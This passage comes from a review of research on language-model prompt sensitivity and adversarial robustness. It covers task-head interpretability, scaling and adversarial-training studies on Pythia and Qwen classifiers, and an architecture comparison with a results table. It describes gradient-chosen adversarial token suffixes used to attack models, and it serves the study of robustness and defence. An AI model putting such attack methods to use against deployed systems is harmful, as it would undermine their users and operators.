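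On prompts that the model answered correctly, instructions and examples shared an average of 73 percent of these heads. The researchers then copied the heads' average outputs into a prompt with no stated task, such as "Japan:", and amplified them. This recovered between 10 and 90 percent of performance, depending on the task. Outputs copied from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have the same effect.

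The strength of the heads helps explain why some wordings fail. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and did so more strongly. As the researchers added examples, accuracy rose with the number or strength of active heads in 14 of the 17 tasks. Copying these heads' amplified outputs from successful prompts into failed ones corrected some of the failures. It also made more retrieval heads, whose outputs translate to the answer itself ("Tokyo"), produce the right answer.

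A prompt can also activate the wrong task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of the maker, Dodge. North Korea is both the maker and the country of origin of the Hwasong-6 missile, so that example fits two tasks. Such prompts weakened the attention heads for the intended task and strengthened those for the competing one.

This is good evidence that weak task signals cause some failures, but the signals are only part of the explanation. Their effect varied greatly between tasks, preparing the word lists required judgement, and the tasks were simple enough to describe in a word or two. The results are also compatible with the unstable interactions that Qin and colleagues found, since a model can represent the task in the same heads under two wordings but use different words of the question to choose its answer. *Understanding the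 Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) is more abstract. It treats the model as a mathematical function and uses a Taylor expansion to approximate how the output changes near a given input.

### Size, adversarial training and the cost of attack

The effect of size is easier to isolate in Pythia, a family of models with consistent designs, trained on public data. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into text classifiers. Their main attack, much like that of He and colleagues, used gradients to choose ten tokens and appended them to each text.

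Being larger did not reliably protect the classifiers. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. Size mattered less overall in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers suspect this is partly because Qwen's training dataset is huge and much of it was written by larger models.

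Adversarial training helped much more consistently. In each round, the researchers attacked 200 more texts, added them to a pool and trained the classifier on a mixture of clean and attacked texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, usually without reducing accuracy on clean text. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but used more computation overall, because each round required more.

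Larger models also kept most of their protection against a weaker attack that inserted the tokens near the end of the text instead of after it, while smaller models kept less. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues then asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2 percent of the time as the defender trains for longer. The relationship was roughly

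$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,b},\qquad b<1$$

If b were 0.5, for example, doubling the computation spent on defence would increase the computation an attacker needs by only 41 percent. The attacker had the advantage at every model size studied, but the advantage shrank as models grew. The researchers suggest that if this trend continues, defence could eventually take less computation than attack. That is a long extrapolation from classifiers to the much larger models that people use.

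The study did not measure interpretability, so it can't show whether the added robustness made the larger models harder to trace. Its classifiers would be a good test of Bereska and colleagues' spare-capacity explanation. If that explanation is right, the largest Pythia models should gain features on a simple task such as spam detection, and the smallest should gain fewer or lose some.

### Three designs trained on the same data

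An earlier paper, *Towards Resilient and Efficient LLMs* (Fan and Tao, 2024), controlled for both size and data by comparing three models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens from the same dataset. Transformer++ is a strong standard design. The Gated Linear Attention (GLA) Transformer uses a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. MatMul-Free LM replaces matrix multiplication with simpler operations such as addition.

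Each model was fine-tuned on four language tasks and tested on ordinary texts and on a published set of adversarial texts. The table shows averages.

| Design | Accuracy, ordinary texts | Accuracy, attacked texts | Relative fall in accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ | 85.8% | 72.3% | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| GLA Transformer | 83.6% | 74.2% | 11.2% | 8.4% |
| MatMul-Free LM | 83.5% | 72.9% | 12.7% | 9.0% |

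The efficient designs lost less accuracy, partly because they started lower. Their attack success rates were less than one percentage point below the standard design's, and Fan and Tao report no repeated runs to show whether this gap is due to chance. They also tested all three models on the same attacked texts, rather than searching for each design's weaknesses. They suggest that GLA's gates filter out irrelevant text, but they did not test this.

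They did not compare how easy the models are to interpret, and some of the usual measures would not transfer. The token weights in their formula for linear attention need not sum to one, and MatMul-Free LM replaces ordinary attention with a recurrent unit. Attention entropy would therefore have to be redefined before anyone could use it to compare these designs with a standard transformer. Masking words would work on all three, but with the same risk of distortion that Crothers and colleagues found between BERT and RoBERTa.
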